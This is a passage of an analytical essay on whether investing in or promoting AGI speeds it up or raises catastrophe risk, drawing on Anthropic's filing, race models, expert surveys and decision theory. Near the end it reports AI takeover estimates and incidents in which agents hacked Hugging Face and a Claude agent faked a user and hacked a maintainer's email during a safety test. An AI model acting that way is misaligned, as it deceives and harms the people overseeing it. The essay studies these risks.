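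Competition for staff works in a similar way. In 2025 Meta offered leading researchers enormous pay packages, but much of that money went to people who would have been working on AI anyway. High pay should draw more people into the field over time, but training a researcher takes years. Developers hope to avoid the shortage by having AI do the research. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a close reading of the document Anthropic filed in October before its share sale, describes this as the company's core business plan. If it works, developers will be able to buy research labor almost as directly as they buy computing power.

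### Is money still the obstacle?

Mowshowitz's figures from the filing suggest that Anthropic was not short of cash even before it sold shares to the public. It had raised $141 billion in total and still had $131 billion, and in the first half of 2026 it took in $3.9 billion more cash than it spent. Someone who gave it another $10 million in October would have been adding to money that it mostly hadn't spent yet.

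However, Anthropic had also committed to spending about $800 billion on computing power, and Mowshowitz expects it to need more. Its cash covered about a sixth of that commitment. With the money from November's share sales, and if it had spent nothing in the meantime, it would have had nearly a third. It has to get the rest from customers, lenders or investors. Suppliers agreed to contracts of this size partly because they expected Anthropic to be able to raise money later, so investors' enthusiasm can affect how much a company builds well before it spends their money.

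How long Anthropic's cash lasts depends on how fast its spending grows. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, an Epoch AI estimate by Josh You, puts the company's spending on computing and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. At the 2026 rate, $10 million pays for a little over two hours and $10,000 for about eight seconds. If spending stayed at the 2026 rate, $131 billion would last more than three years without any income from customers. If spending kept quadrupling every year, the money would last about 15 months, and the November sales would add about five months.

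In August, Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) used Anthropic as a test case and concluded that financing was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle to growth in computing power at the leading developers. The Information, reporting on a panel of executives from Nebius, CoreWeave and Lambda, which rent out AI computing power, said instead that capital had become the main bottleneck. The three companies need to raise a lot of money, so they have an interest in promoting this view. The report also cited an estimate by Nvidia's chief executive that a gigawatt of capacity can cost as much as $50 billion.

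Both views could be right, because a developer with plenty of cash may depend on a data-centre company that can't borrow enough to build. Even the largest technology companies may need outside money. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* reports that the combined capital spending of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was on course to exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter of 2026. An investor who lends to a company building data centres may therefore do more to speed up AGI than one who buys shares in a famous developer.

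### Would someone else have paid?

Goertzel's claim that the race would go on without him raises both a moral question, whether it excuses anyone, and an empirical one, whether it is true. The empirical answer can differ from one investment to the next. If one investor refuses to put in $10 million and others supply $9 million of it, the company ends up with $1 million less. By the earlier calculation, the resulting delay would be about two days instead of 19. If others supply the full amount three months later, the refusal delays the funding but does not reduce it.

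The evidence for high replaceability is strongest for the big developers in 2026. Anthropic's banks wanted every share they could get. Private funding for AI more than halved between the first and third quarters of the year, yet Anthropic's quarterly spending on computing power roughly tripled, from about $3 billion to nearly $10 billion, because it had raised $65 billion in May and its sales were growing. Its third-quarter revenue of $16.8 billion exceeded its spending on computing power, so people who promote its products may now do as much for its research as people who promote its shares. Two quarters is too short a time to show what a lasting fall in investment would do. The $800 billion of commitments equals about twelve years of revenue at the third-quarter rate, and a company with commitments that large would be exposed if investors lost interest before its sales caught up.

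Small and unfashionable projects have a harder time finding replacement funding. When the Singularity Institute stopped funding OpenCog, Goertzel had no other donor ready to take over. DeepMind found backers in 2010, but it had few people to ask and might have started later or smaller if Thiel had said no.

People in the industry have also acted as though funding for their rivals could be prevented. In October 2022 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote to its board about a step that he thought would discourage competing releases and make it "harder for new efforts to get funded". Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, quotes the email, which was revealed in Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman. If Altman was right, money for one developer can reduce the money available to others, and a promoter's net effect on the field is smaller than the sum raised. But success can also attract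 imitators. ChatGPT came out in November 2022, and investors have since funded new efforts on an unprecedented scale.

### Do warnings promote AGI too?

If encouragement can speed up AGI by drawing attention to it, warnings can too. In February 2023 Altman wrote that Eliezer Yudkowsky, the founder of the Singularity Institute, had "done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else". Altman said that Yudkowsky had got many people interested in AGI, helped DeepMind get funded when hardly anyone took the idea seriously, and been critical in the decision to start OpenAI (post reproduced in the newsletter Smoking Robot, 2023).

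Altman had a motive to say this, since Yudkowsky had been criticising companies like his. The claim about DeepMind fits its known history, because its founders met Thiel through the institute's conference. The phrase "more than anyone else" is much harder to believe. Engineers were making neural networks work better then, and companies had commercial reasons to fund them whether or not anyone had warned about superintelligence.

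The institute, now MIRI, decided in 2018 to keep most of its new research private by default, partly for fear that the results might help others build AGI. Some people who share this fear suspect that published safety research as a whole has made matters slightly worse for the same reason.

Critics on the other side go further and say that companies warn about extinction to raise money. In *The Politics Of Superintelligence* (Noema, December 2025), O'Sullivan argues that talk of superintelligence justifies enormous valuations for companies without steady profits. In his account, a company that claims to be building humanity's last invention can ask investors to ignore normal business measures and present itself as the only one responsible enough to do the job. He notes that since the mid-twentieth century people have promised human-level AI within a couple of decades, which is soon enough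 to justify investment but too distant for anyone to hold the forecasters to account. Investors then put in money because AGI seems near, researchers follow the money, and other approaches to AI get too little funding. Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026) similarly argues that insiders who warn of extinction are really saying that their work is supremely important and deserves unprecedented investment.

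O'Sullivan plausibly argues that a forecast can attract the money that helps to fulfil it, and his argument fits Goertzel's appeals as well as Altman's. But he also calls the focus on catastrophe "neither accidental nor benign", which is a claim about motive, and companies can profit from a belief without spreading it for that reason.

In *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, the blogger Scott Alexander (2026) disputes the claim about motive, pointing out that many experts with nothing to sell are worried too. In a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, most of them academics without company ties, more than half gave at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly permanent and severe. Geoffrey Hinton left Google in 2023 to warn people about the danger. Other researchers, including Jacob Coxon, who left Anthropic in September 2026, have probably given up millions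 of dollars in shares by resigning. Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, says he isn't worried and runs an AI company worth $3 billion, so founders can evidently raise money without predicting doom.

Alexander also shows that some company leaders held these views before they had companies. Dario Amodei was discussing the danger of superintelligence with Yudkowsky in 2013, when he did not work in the technology industry and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic existed. In 2017, while working at OpenAI, he said publicly that he hoped AI developers would cooperate on safety. Finally, Alexander argues that such a marketing plot would be very foolish.

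This is good evidence that Amodei believes what he says. It is weaker evidence about how companies use the belief, because someone can sincerely fear a technology and still notice that the fear impresses investors. Anthropic seems to have judged that it doesn't impress them much. Mowshowitz found that the company's filing mentions existential risk only briefly and plays down the danger, apparently to sound like a normal company. If Anthropic were using the risk of extinction to attract investors, a filing written for prospective shareholders would probably say more about it.

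Michael Serazio (2026), who studies media at Boston College, argues in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch* that warnings from Coxon and Amodei help to sell AI whether or not they intend it. He expects people to reason that if AI can wipe out civilisation, it can surely deal with their email. He accepts that the danger may be real, so his argument is compatible with nearly everything Alexander says. However, in his own study of more than seventy television commercials for AI, Serazio found themes such as efficiency and entrepreneurial empowerment, and the companies showed AI organising book clubs and helping with children's fan letters. When companies pay for advertising, they seem to prefer to make AI look harmless.

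In September 2026, in the week when people inside Anthropic were saying publicly that AI could destroy humanity, the news site Axios looked at how investors were responding to such warnings. In *AI doomerism isn't on investors' list of worries*, Peck (2026) reports that Naveen Sarma, an analyst at the credit-rating company S&P, answered "No" when asked whether investors cared about an AI apocalypse. Mandeep Singh of Bloomberg Intelligence thought the danger was, if anything, good for sales, because companies and governments would have to buy AI to defend themselves against AI. He also thought the attention was just what a company wants while presenting itself to investors before a share sale.

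Others disagreed. The investor Paul Kedrosky said some investors feared the talk would backfire by leading the White House to take a stake in the company, which would dilute other shareholders' stakes. Mark Malek, chief investment officer at the brokerage Siebert, worried more about an ordinary failure, like the faulty software update that wiped out a good part of the security company CrowdStrike's market value.

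These few interviews describe what investors think, not how they invested. They support Sarma's indifference and Singh's optimism about equally well. Still, few, if any, people in them were less willing to fund AI because it might kill people. A warning to investors is therefore unlikely to slow AGI by frightening them, and it may speed it up a little.

Intent matters when judging the person who gives a warning, but the warning's effect on AGI depends on how people respond to it. Yudkowsky wanted to prevent a disaster, but some of his readers started AI companies. A founder might exaggerate the danger to attract money and instead persuade a government to impose strict rules. The same warning can both attract investment and lead to regulation, so the amount of money it raises is a poor measure of whether giving it was a mistake.

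Warnings about AGI are probably less likely to encourage investment now than they once were. In 2010 most investors had never considered AGI, and a talk about its dangers could be the first they heard that someone might build it. Most investors in 2026 already know that AI is powerful, so a warning gives them little new reason to invest, but voters and officials can still learn something new from it.

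## How could more money make a catastrophe more likely?

Critics who say that promoting investment in AGI makes a catastrophe more likely usually argue that it feeds a race, in which each developer cuts safety work to finish before the others. They have to show that money does something like this, for example that it makes developers less careful or increases their number, because reaching AGI sooner isn't necessarily dangerous. If a developer finished two years early but did all the same safety work, the main loss would be two years in which governments and outside researchers could have prepared.

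### A race to finish first

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a small mathematical model of this worry. Several teams compete to build the first AI. Each has a capability, a random number between 0 and a maximum µ, and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works properly, so a winner with a safety level of 0.7 has a 30% chance of causing a disaster.

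A team's payoff is 1 if it succeeds and 0 if there is a disaster. If another team succeeds, its payoff is 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between teams. At *e* = 0 the teams don't care who wins, and at *e* = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

The simplest case is one in which no team knows how capable anyone is, including itself. In equilibrium, when no team can do better by changing only its own choice, all *n* teams choose the same safety level *s*. A team that lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/µ, and winning in place of a rival is worth *s* × *e*. But it also adds ε to the risk of disaster in the cases where it would have won anyway, which have a probability of 1/*n*. The team stops cutting when the gain equals the loss, so *se*/µ = 1/*n*, which gives

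*s* = µ/(*en*)

or complete safety if that number is above 1. With µ and *e* both equal to 1, two teams choose a safety level of 1/2, and the chance of disaster is 50%. Five teams choose 1/5, and the chance of disaster is 80%. In a crowded race, a team is less likely to win by being careful, so it has less to lose by being careless.

If every team knows every capability, the most capable team always wins, and its safety level equals its lead over the second team divided by *e*. If it took more precautions than that, the second team would gain by taking fewer and overtaking it. Armstrong and colleagues also work out the case where each team knows only its own capability. With µ = 1, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

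| What teams know | Two teams, *e* = 1 | Five teams, *e* = 1 | Two teams, *e* = 0.5 | Five teams, *e* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 50% | 80% | 0% | 60% |
| Their own capability | 67% | 83% | 56% | 72% |
| Everyone's capability | 67% | 83% | 42% | 67% |

Less enmity between teams always makes the race safer, and ignorance about capabilities never makes it more dangerous. Extra teams usually add danger, except when teams know only their own capabilities and capability matters much more for winning than cutting corners does. With µ = 4 and *e* = 0.5, for example, the risk falls slightly, from 4.7% with two teams to 4.0% with five. This happens because only the weaker teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against more competitors.

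The model doesn't include money, but funding could change its inputs. Funding a new team increases *n*. When capabilities are public and *e* = 1, funding the leader can make the race safer, since the chance of disaster is 80% with a lead of 0.2 and 40% with a lead of 0.6. Funding a close second narrows the lead and raises the risk. Money that raised every team's capability equally would change nothing, because only the differences matter. So the model supports criticism of raising money for a new competitor much better than it supports criticism of investment in general.

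### When richer developers are safer

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models a race in which firms divide a limited budget between speed and safety. When the same total is split among more firms, they spend more of it on speed, and the risk of doom rises. In the model, giving each firm more money always brings AGI sooner, but it increases the danger only when the number of firms is above a critical level. With fewer firms, more money can make the race safer, because each firm can spend more on safety as well as on speed.

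Above the critical number, firms keep racing even though they expect AGI to do them more harm than good. Dziuda told UChicago Harris (2026), her university's policy school, that this happens because a catastrophe caused by a rival would hurt a firm whether or not it had joined the race, so it may as well try to win. She suggests limiting the number of competitors while supporting those that remain. An individual investor would find this hard to apply because they would need to know whether the industry is above or below the critical number.

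*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models how the number of competing labs affects the probability of catastrophe. It covers the period between AI that automates machine-learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Labs compete for a commercial prize, and a catastrophe at any of them ruins them all. In the model, the probability of catastrophe is 53% with two labs, 75% with three, and 81% with four or five. Gan took the 75% from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and fitted the model to it, so these figures are not estimates of the real danger and only the differences between them are informative.

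Each lab in this model gets the full benefit of reaching AGI earlier but counts only its own share of the extra danger. It will wait another month only if that removes 33 times as much risk as the labs would require if they decided together.

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) find that even firms that care only about profit will not necessarily race. They model two firms that can change speed at any time. The risk of disaster begins when the leading firm's capability gets ahead of safety research. If the danger is low, both firms race. If it is high enough, racing is no longer an equilibrium, and the leader can profitably pause until safety research catches up. In between, either outcome is possible, depending on what each firm expects the other to do.

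Fudenberg and Koh also find that restraint is harder when firms can hide their progress, because one firm can build a lead before the other responds. This seems to contradict the earlier model, in which ignorance was safest, but the teams in that model choose once and cannot react to what they learn later. Real developers can watch each other's releases and change course, so the newer result is probably the better guide.

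Some evidence suggests that people behave as the race models predict. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, had 338 people play a race game in pairs. In each round, a player chose either safe development, which moved them forward one step, or unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps and earned them more right away but added to their risk of a setback at the end. Players were more likely to choose unsafe development after their opponent had done so, and when they were behind.

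If developers respond in the same way, a huge funding round for one could make its rivals less careful. But the evidence for this is fairly weak. The experiment supported neither of the hypotheses the researchers registered in advance, and they found these patterns by exploring the data afterwards. The effect of falling behind was statistically significant in one version of their full analysis but not in another. The players also risked only their own winnings, while a developer would be risking everyone's lives.

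What investors fund may matter as well as how much they spend. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) finds that firms are more likely to release AI too early when their technologies are similar, although firms sometimes wait to learn from a rival's experience. If that is right, funding another large language model company would add more pressure to release early than funding an unusual design like OpenCog.

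### More teams that could be wrong

More teams can add danger even if nobody is racing. *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) considers situations in which any member of a group can act alone in a way that affects everyone. In 1859, for example, the landowner Thomas Austin brought a dozen or two rabbits to Australia, thinking that a few could do little harm. Many other people could have done the same and hadn't, but their restraint didn't protect anyone once Austin went ahead. The rabbits destroyed large areas of farmland.

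When any one of several teams can build an AI system on its own, the most optimistic team decides whether it gets built. If the system is dangerous and each team independently has a 10% chance of wrongly judging it safe, the chance that at least one of *n* teams makes that mistake is 1 − 0.9ⁿ, which is 65% for ten teams and 88% for twenty. This is true even if no team is greedy or unusually careless. If investors increased the number of teams from ten to twenty, better safety research would have to halve each team's chance of error, to 5%, to bring the risk back to about 64%.

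These figures depend heavily on the teams making mistakes independently. If all the teams relied on the same safety test, and the test had a 10% chance of being wrong, the chance of a mistake would be 10% for ten teams or for twenty, because they would all be right or wrong together. Real AI teams read the same research and hire from one another, so the true figure is probably well below 65%. But shared errors are dangerous too, because no one will object if everyone trusts the same faulty test.

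The calculation also treats the teams as a random sample, but people who judge AGI too dangerous are unlikely to start an AGI company. Bostrom and colleagues make a similar point about who should have a vote on a risky project, noting that some people lack the means to carry it out only because they decided long ago that it was a bad idea. Investors may strengthen this selection if they prefer confident founders. In that case, each team's chance of wrongly judging its system safe would be higher than a typical expert's.

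Bostrom and colleagues propose that people in this position should hold back more than their own judgement suggests. One way is to ask what they would believe if they knew everyone else had decided against going ahead. Another is to go ahead only if a majority of those able to act would probably approve. Bostrom and colleagues admit that this could suppress valuable dissent, since much of what people now regard as progress began with mavericks. But it may be impossible to undo the release of an uncontrollable AI, whereas a mistaken theory can usually be corrected after it is published.

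The curse can apply to investors too. If nine rich people refuse to fund a project because they think it is dangerous, the tenth can still pay for it. Goertzel's situation was a little different, because many of the people he approached doubted that OpenCog would work, so their refusals were only weak evidence about its safety.

### What investors want

Investors can also affect safety by pressing a developer to grow. Money and chips spent on safety research don't directly bring in customers, and the victims of an accident would mostly be outsiders. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that companies that delay a release for more testing risk losing customers to less cautious ones. The report also finds little evidence about how well companies' voluntary safety measures work over the long term.

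Expectations of growth are high. Anthropic's revenue rose by 45% in the third quarter of 2026, yet Mowshowitz reports that its value on prediction markets fell by about 4% on the news. Testing a finished model for three months before selling it would be expensive in such a market. Mowshowitz also reports that Anthropic told investors it would lose to its rivals if its plan to automate AI research failed, which is close to promising to speed up the work that many people fear most.

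Research is an obvious place for investors to look for savings. SAN's *Going public puts Anthropic's safety mission under new pressure*, published before the filing, reported that Anthropic was spending almost all its revenue on research and development, compared with up to 15% at Google. Company leaders expected that share to fall to 65% in the coming years. If revenue doubled while the share fell from 100% to 65%, the research budget would still grow by 30%. But safety researchers would have to compete for that money with colleagues building the next model.

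There are signs that safety loses this kind of competition. Gan (2026) notes in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* that in 2023 OpenAI promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then, spread over four years, to research on controlling superintelligence. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) reports that OpenAI later disbanded its superalignment team, the only one it had for that problem, and cites a survey in which 70% of machine-learning experts wanted safety research to have a higher priority. This evidence suggests that developers spend too little on safety, but it does not show that investors are the reason, since managers who wanted to beat a rival might have made the same choices with their own money.

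Shareholders also have limited power over Anthropic. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) explains that the company must balance shareholders' financial interests against both its stated purpose of developing AI responsibly and the interests of people its conduct affects. A trust whose members have no financial stake can elect a majority of the board, and the founders hold 50.1% of the votes on most other matters. Mowshowitz is less reassured because the founders and employees together can overrule the trust, and because he thinks the trust looks more like a good governance body than one focused on AI safety.

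Shareholders who can't outvote the founders can still put pressure on a company by refusing to buy its next issue of shares, and Anthropic may need their money because its spending commitments far exceed its cash. A donation would not create this pressure. The more a developer promises to spend before it has the money, the harder it will be to slow down, even if its directors want to.

### Paying for safety

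Promoters reply that safety research needs money too. Researchers need powerful models to study and computing power to run experiments, and in 2010 there was hardly any of either. In a scenario from Gan's paper on safety computing, the risk of catastrophe falls from 75% to 51% if a lab shifts computing power from its customers to safety research, mostly early on, and customers lose about a ninth of the service they would have had in the period. If the risk starts at 25%, it falls to 14%. Early safety research helps most because people can use its findings at every later stage.

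This is a version of differential technological development, an idea Gan credits to Bostrom. It aims to change the order in which technologies arrive by speeding up protective ones and holding back dangerous ones. On this view, the total matters less than what the money buys. If a developer divided a $10 million investment as Gan's labs divide their computing power, $5 million would go to capabilities research and $500,000 to safety research. A donor could instead give the whole $10 million to safety research. Gan assumes the 5% share for safety rather than measuring it, so a real developer's share might be larger or smaller.

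Some kinds of learning take time, so a developer that doubles both its capabilities research and its safety research may still increase the danger. Each new capability would have the same amount of safety research behind it, but would arrive in half the time. Gan assumes that half of safety learning at the normal rate would happen without any dedicated computing power, and that quadrupling the safety share makes learning only 1.5 times as fast. If that is roughly right, money can speed up AI more easily than it can speed up our understanding of it. Some safety research also makes AI more capable, so a donor who funds only safety may still speed up AI.

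Promoters of a particular company add that a careful developer can influence the others only if it is ahead. The race models partly support this, since a team with a comfortable lead can afford more precautions, and Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that a firm that credibly commits to caution can prompt its rivals to slow down too. But the lead helps only if the company uses it for safety, and investors may have funded that lead to earn more. Rivals can also raise money to catch up. And nearly every developer can describe itself as the careful one, so if investors all act on this argument, they will fund the whole field.

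### Chips that pile up during a pause

Delay can also be dangerous, because developers who stop training more powerful models but keep buying chips will have much more computing power when they start again. Progress could then be more sudden than if they had never stopped. In Gan's model of competing labs, computing power doubles every six months, so after a 12-month pause the labs would have four times as much and could do research about twice as fast as when they stopped. Because computing power keeps growing, a lab that halves the share it gives to capabilities research increases its time to finish from 18 months to about 22, rather than to 36.

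Slowing down also means spending longer with AI that is already dangerous. Gan separates the danger of keeping a powerful model in use, which builds up every month, from the danger of training a stronger one, which comes with each advance. Slower development reduces neither danger unless people use the extra time to learn how to make AI safer.

If safety researchers do learn during a delay, it can be worth it even though computing power accumulates. In Gan's model, when the three labs slow down together by enough to finish 12 months later, the probability of catastrophe falls from 75% to 47%. This result assumes that safety researchers learn steadily throughout. The accumulated computing power could make later progress more sudden, which is worse than gradual progress at the same level of safety knowledge, but a pause is meant to raise that level.

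The argument is weaker still against people who object to investment. It assumes that chips keep arriving during the pause, but investors are paying for many of those chips, so continued investment would add to the dangerous stock of computing power that promoters warn about. The warning has more force when investors hold back from AGI but keep funding data centres for ordinary AI services. Anthropic calls its computing power "a single, fungible pool", in a passage that Gan quotes, and a developer with such a pool could later move chips from serving customers to research.

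### Could safety research make things worse?

In *AI Safety: A Climb to Armageddon?*, Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne argue that safety measures can be dangerous. They imagine a rock climber who is certain to fall. Four feet above the ground, she asks for chalk, which will help her climb higher but won't stop her falling. It would be kinder to refuse, since a fall from four feet might break a bone but one from higher up could kill her.

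They apply this to AI in four steps:

1. A safety failure is certain to happen at some point. (They suggest counting any event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths.)
2. The more powerful AI is when it first fails, the worse the result will probably be.
3. Safety measures postpone the first failure, so AI will probably be more powerful when it comes.
4. We shouldn't do something if we expect it to make things worse.

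One argument concludes that we shouldn't make AI safer, because doing so would make the next accident much more destructive. The argument doesn't extend to airline checklists or sterile surgical instruments, which don't have that effect. On this view, money could make the problem worse, because AI that seems safe attracts funding, and the funding brings dangerous AI sooner.

The first reply they consider is optimism, the view that safety can improve faster than danger and so prevent the failure altogether. They think this is unlikely because safety has to be nearly perfect yet depends on fallible people and machines, while causing damage takes no precision. Even if safety and danger stayed in balance on average, a brief lapse would be enough to cause the failure.

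They give good reasons to expect an accident eventually if the dangerous period never ends, but it might end. If the risk of failure were 5% a year for 50 years, the chance of at least one failure would be 92%. Cutting the risk to 1% a year would lower that chance to about 40%. Gan's model assumes the period will end, on the grounds that a very capable AI still under control might help make its successors safe. Whether safety research can prevent a catastrophe or only postpone it depends largely on whether the dangerous period ends.

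Another reply appeals to mitigation, which means limiting the damage when AI fails. Cappelen and colleagues doubt that mitigation can keep up as AI becomes more powerful, and some harm, such as death, can't be undone. But they accept that some measures both prevent failures and limit the damage from them. Handles fixed to the rock, for example, would help the climber go higher, but she could also grab them as she fell. They concede that the second step of their argument may not hold for such measures.

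The replies that Cappelen and colleagues call holism look beyond the first failure. People might learn from it, AI's benefits might outweigh even a terrible accident, or the worst might be coming whatever we do, in which case we should at least prevent the smaller disasters before it. Cappelen and colleagues answer that the same reasoning applies to each climb in turn, that the benefits are very speculative, and that a small disaster might make people careful enough to avoid a large one.

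Cappelen and colleagues' argument that a small early failure is better than a large later one holds only if the small failure makes developers stop, or at least slow down. If developers patch the fault and carry on, both disasters happen. Cappelen and colleagues offer no evidence that a small disaster would make developers stop, and the race models give some reason to think it wouldn't, because each developer would still fear losing to the others.

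In Gan's race model, safety measures make labs race faster but still reduce the risk of catastrophe. When Gan requires every lab to devote 25% of its computing power to safety instead of 5%, the labs increase the share they devote to capabilities research from 50% to 75%. The probability of catastrophe falls from 75% to 53.6%. When Gan makes safety research more productive instead, the faster race cancels between a quarter and a third of the benefit.

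This is a reason to fund safety research, but not all work that is called safety research. A technique that makes a dangerous model reliable enough to sell makes it easier for the developer to go on to build more dangerous ones. A test that shows the model is too dangerous to release can halt development, as long as the developer can afford to act on the result.

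## Is it reckless to go ahead when nobody can estimate the danger?

Going ahead without knowing the odds of harm isn't always reckless, because people often have to act before they know them. It becomes reckless when the possible harm is enormous and the people in charge could reasonably learn more but don't try, or wouldn't stop if the findings were bad. Experts still know very little about the odds of harm from AGI.

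### What the experts think

Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, surveyed people who had published in six leading AI journals and conferences in the previous year. They did this in autumn 2023, and 2,778 people took part, about 15% of those they contacted. Many of them estimated the probability of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of humanity, each answering one of three versions of the question:

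| Cause | People who answered | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| Future AI advances, within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |

The means are much higher than the medians because a minority gave very high figures. In answer to another question, 68% of the researchers thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones, but nearly half of that group still gave at least a 5% chance to something as bad as extinction.

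These answers are a poor measure of the danger. Extinction through loss of control can't be more likely than extinction from AI by any means, yet the people asked about loss of control gave a median twice as high. The researchers were also inconsistent about timing. They gave even odds that machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047, but when Grace and colleagues asked about every occupation instead, their even-odds date was 2116.

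They also expected AI to need about 22 years to prove theorems good enough for top mathematics journals. Three years later, OpenAI's and Anthropic's systems were producing hundreds of mathematical results in about a month, according to *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026). Researchers who were so wrong about the speed of progress could be just as wrong about its dangers, by either overestimating or underestimating them.

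A more recent panel gave separate estimates of the danger for slow and fast AI progress. For *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the Forecasting Research Institute (2026) asked experts in May and June 2026 how likely AI was to cause a catastrophe that killed more than 10% of humanity within five years. The median expert put the chance of such a catastrophe by 2100 at 2% if AI progressed slowly, and at 10% if by 2030 AI could match or surpass the best humans at both mental and physical tasks. The forecasters said that faster progress would leave governments and the public less time to adapt.

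Other panels gave very different estimates. *Forecasting Existential Risks* reports that specialists in a 2022 tournament gave a median 6% chance of human extinction from any cause by 2100, while superforecasters, people with a record of accurate short-term predictions, gave 1%. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* reports that 272 experts judged 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk to have at least a 10% chance of catastrophic outcomes within five years. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel gave a median of 1% for 2030, even with rapid progress, so either the MIT study's experts meant something much milder by "catastrophic" or the two groups disagree greatly.

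Knowing more about the subject doesn't seem to lead people to agree. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that the experts least familiar with AI safety ideas were also the least worried. Perhaps they would worry more if they read more, but people may also read about AI safety because they are already worried.

### Two warnings and three sceptics

In November 2026 Paul Christiano gave a much higher estimate than most of these. He helped invent the method of training AI on people's ratings of its answers, was head of AI safety at the US government's AI Safety Institute, and had just joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation. Wells (2026) reports in *Driverless* that Christiano told an audience in Toronto there was a high risk of an AI takeover within three years, and that if developers went as fast as possible it was "something like a coin flip". By a takeover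 he meant that AI systems would pursue their own goals and people would be as powerless to stop them as one person against the US military. He thought it reasonably likely that many people would die.

A week later, speaking as a private citizen, he put the risk for the next year at "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk" in an interview with Patel (2026), *Paul Christiano*. Geoffrey Hinton, who spoke at the same event in Toronto, gave no figure. He said that superintelligence was closer than he had ever believed and that nobody knew how to keep it under control, according to Field (2026), *'Sock puppets'*.

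*AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (Forlini, 2026) reports that LeCun blames recent incidents, such as OpenAI's agents hacking the AI company Hugging Face in July, on badly designed sandboxes, the closed environments meant to contain the agents. In Seoul in October, according to the Korean news site iNews24, he added that AI advances gradually in many separate fields, so a superhuman AI could not suddenly appear and take over. He also said that outside mathematics and software, today's AI mostly reproduces what people already know. But AI research depends most on skill in mathematics and software, and the incidents LeCun considers "totally preventable" still happened.

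In *Michael I. Jordan on AI* (Cerf, 2026), Jordan, a pioneer of machine learning, calls superintelligence "a science-fiction term". He thinks the fear comes from naive young employees who have never built real products for real people. That may explain some people's fear, but it doesn't fit Hinton or Christiano.

The psychologist Steven Pinker makes the most developed argument. In his 2018 book *Enlightenment Now*, he wrote that people who fear AI confuse intelligence with the desire to dominate, which evolution gave to humans but engineers need not give to machines. In Pinker (2026), *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, he still distinguishes AI safety, which he supports, from predictions of doom. Christiano's example of a Claude agent is a good reply. By Field's account, the agent posted malicious code during a safety test, and when the project's maintainer stood in its way, it created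 a fake user to argue for the code and hacked his email. A task and a human obstacle were enough to lead to this behavior without any desire to dominate, though the behavior falls far short of taking over the world.

Robbins (2026) reports in *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl* that Pinker has called estimates like Scott Alexander's 25–30% "moods with decimal points". If Pinker is right, a low estimate is a mood too, so a promoter can't use it to reassure people. Robbins also observes that Pinker and Alexander agree that AI is dangerous and that governments should regulate it but not ban it. Informed people put the danger anywhere from almost nothing to about 50% within three years, and the uncertainty is deep because there is no agreed method for deciding between these estimates.

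### Rules for acting without odds

The usual way to weigh a gamble is by its expected value, which is the sum of each outcome's value times its probability. If nobody knows the probability of an outcome, you can average the probabilities that seem credible. Suppose success is worth 1 and a catastrophe is worth −*L*. Going ahead has a positive expected value only if the probability of catastrophe is below 1/(1 + *L*). If a catastrophe is five times as bad as success is good, that limit is about 17%. If it is 99 times as bad, the limit is 1%.

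The standard objection is that the answer depends on invented numbers. Someone who cares mainly about people alive today might choose a small *L* and go ahead, while someone who counts all future generations might choose an *L* in the billions and reject even a tiny risk. But declining to give numbers doesn't avoid the problem, because anyone who goes ahead is acting as though the risk were below the limit.

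Maximin is the rule of choosing the action whose worst possible outcome is least bad, and it doesn't require probabilities. The worst outcome of building AGI is extinction, so someone who follows maximin would presumably not build it. The economist John Harsanyi objected in 1975 that anyone who took this rule seriously could never cross a street, because a car might hit them. Another problem is that humanity could also die out without AGI, for example in a pandemic that AGI might have prevented. If extinction is the worst outcome either way, maximin doesn't favor either choice.

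The philosopher Stephen Gardiner tried to defend the rule by limiting when it applies. In *A Core Precautionary Principle* (2006), he borrowed three conditions from John Rawls. People should use maximin only if they have no reliable probabilities, care little about gains beyond what the cautious choice guarantees, and could face an unacceptable outcome if they choose otherwise. Gardiner added that the threats they consider must be realistic.

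The condition about gains is the hardest to apply to AGI. A healthy young person in a rich country might be content to go without everything AGI could offer, but a patient with a fatal disease, the kind of person Goertzel emphasized, would not. The two would therefore reach different conclusions by applying Gardiner's rule, even if they agreed about every fact.

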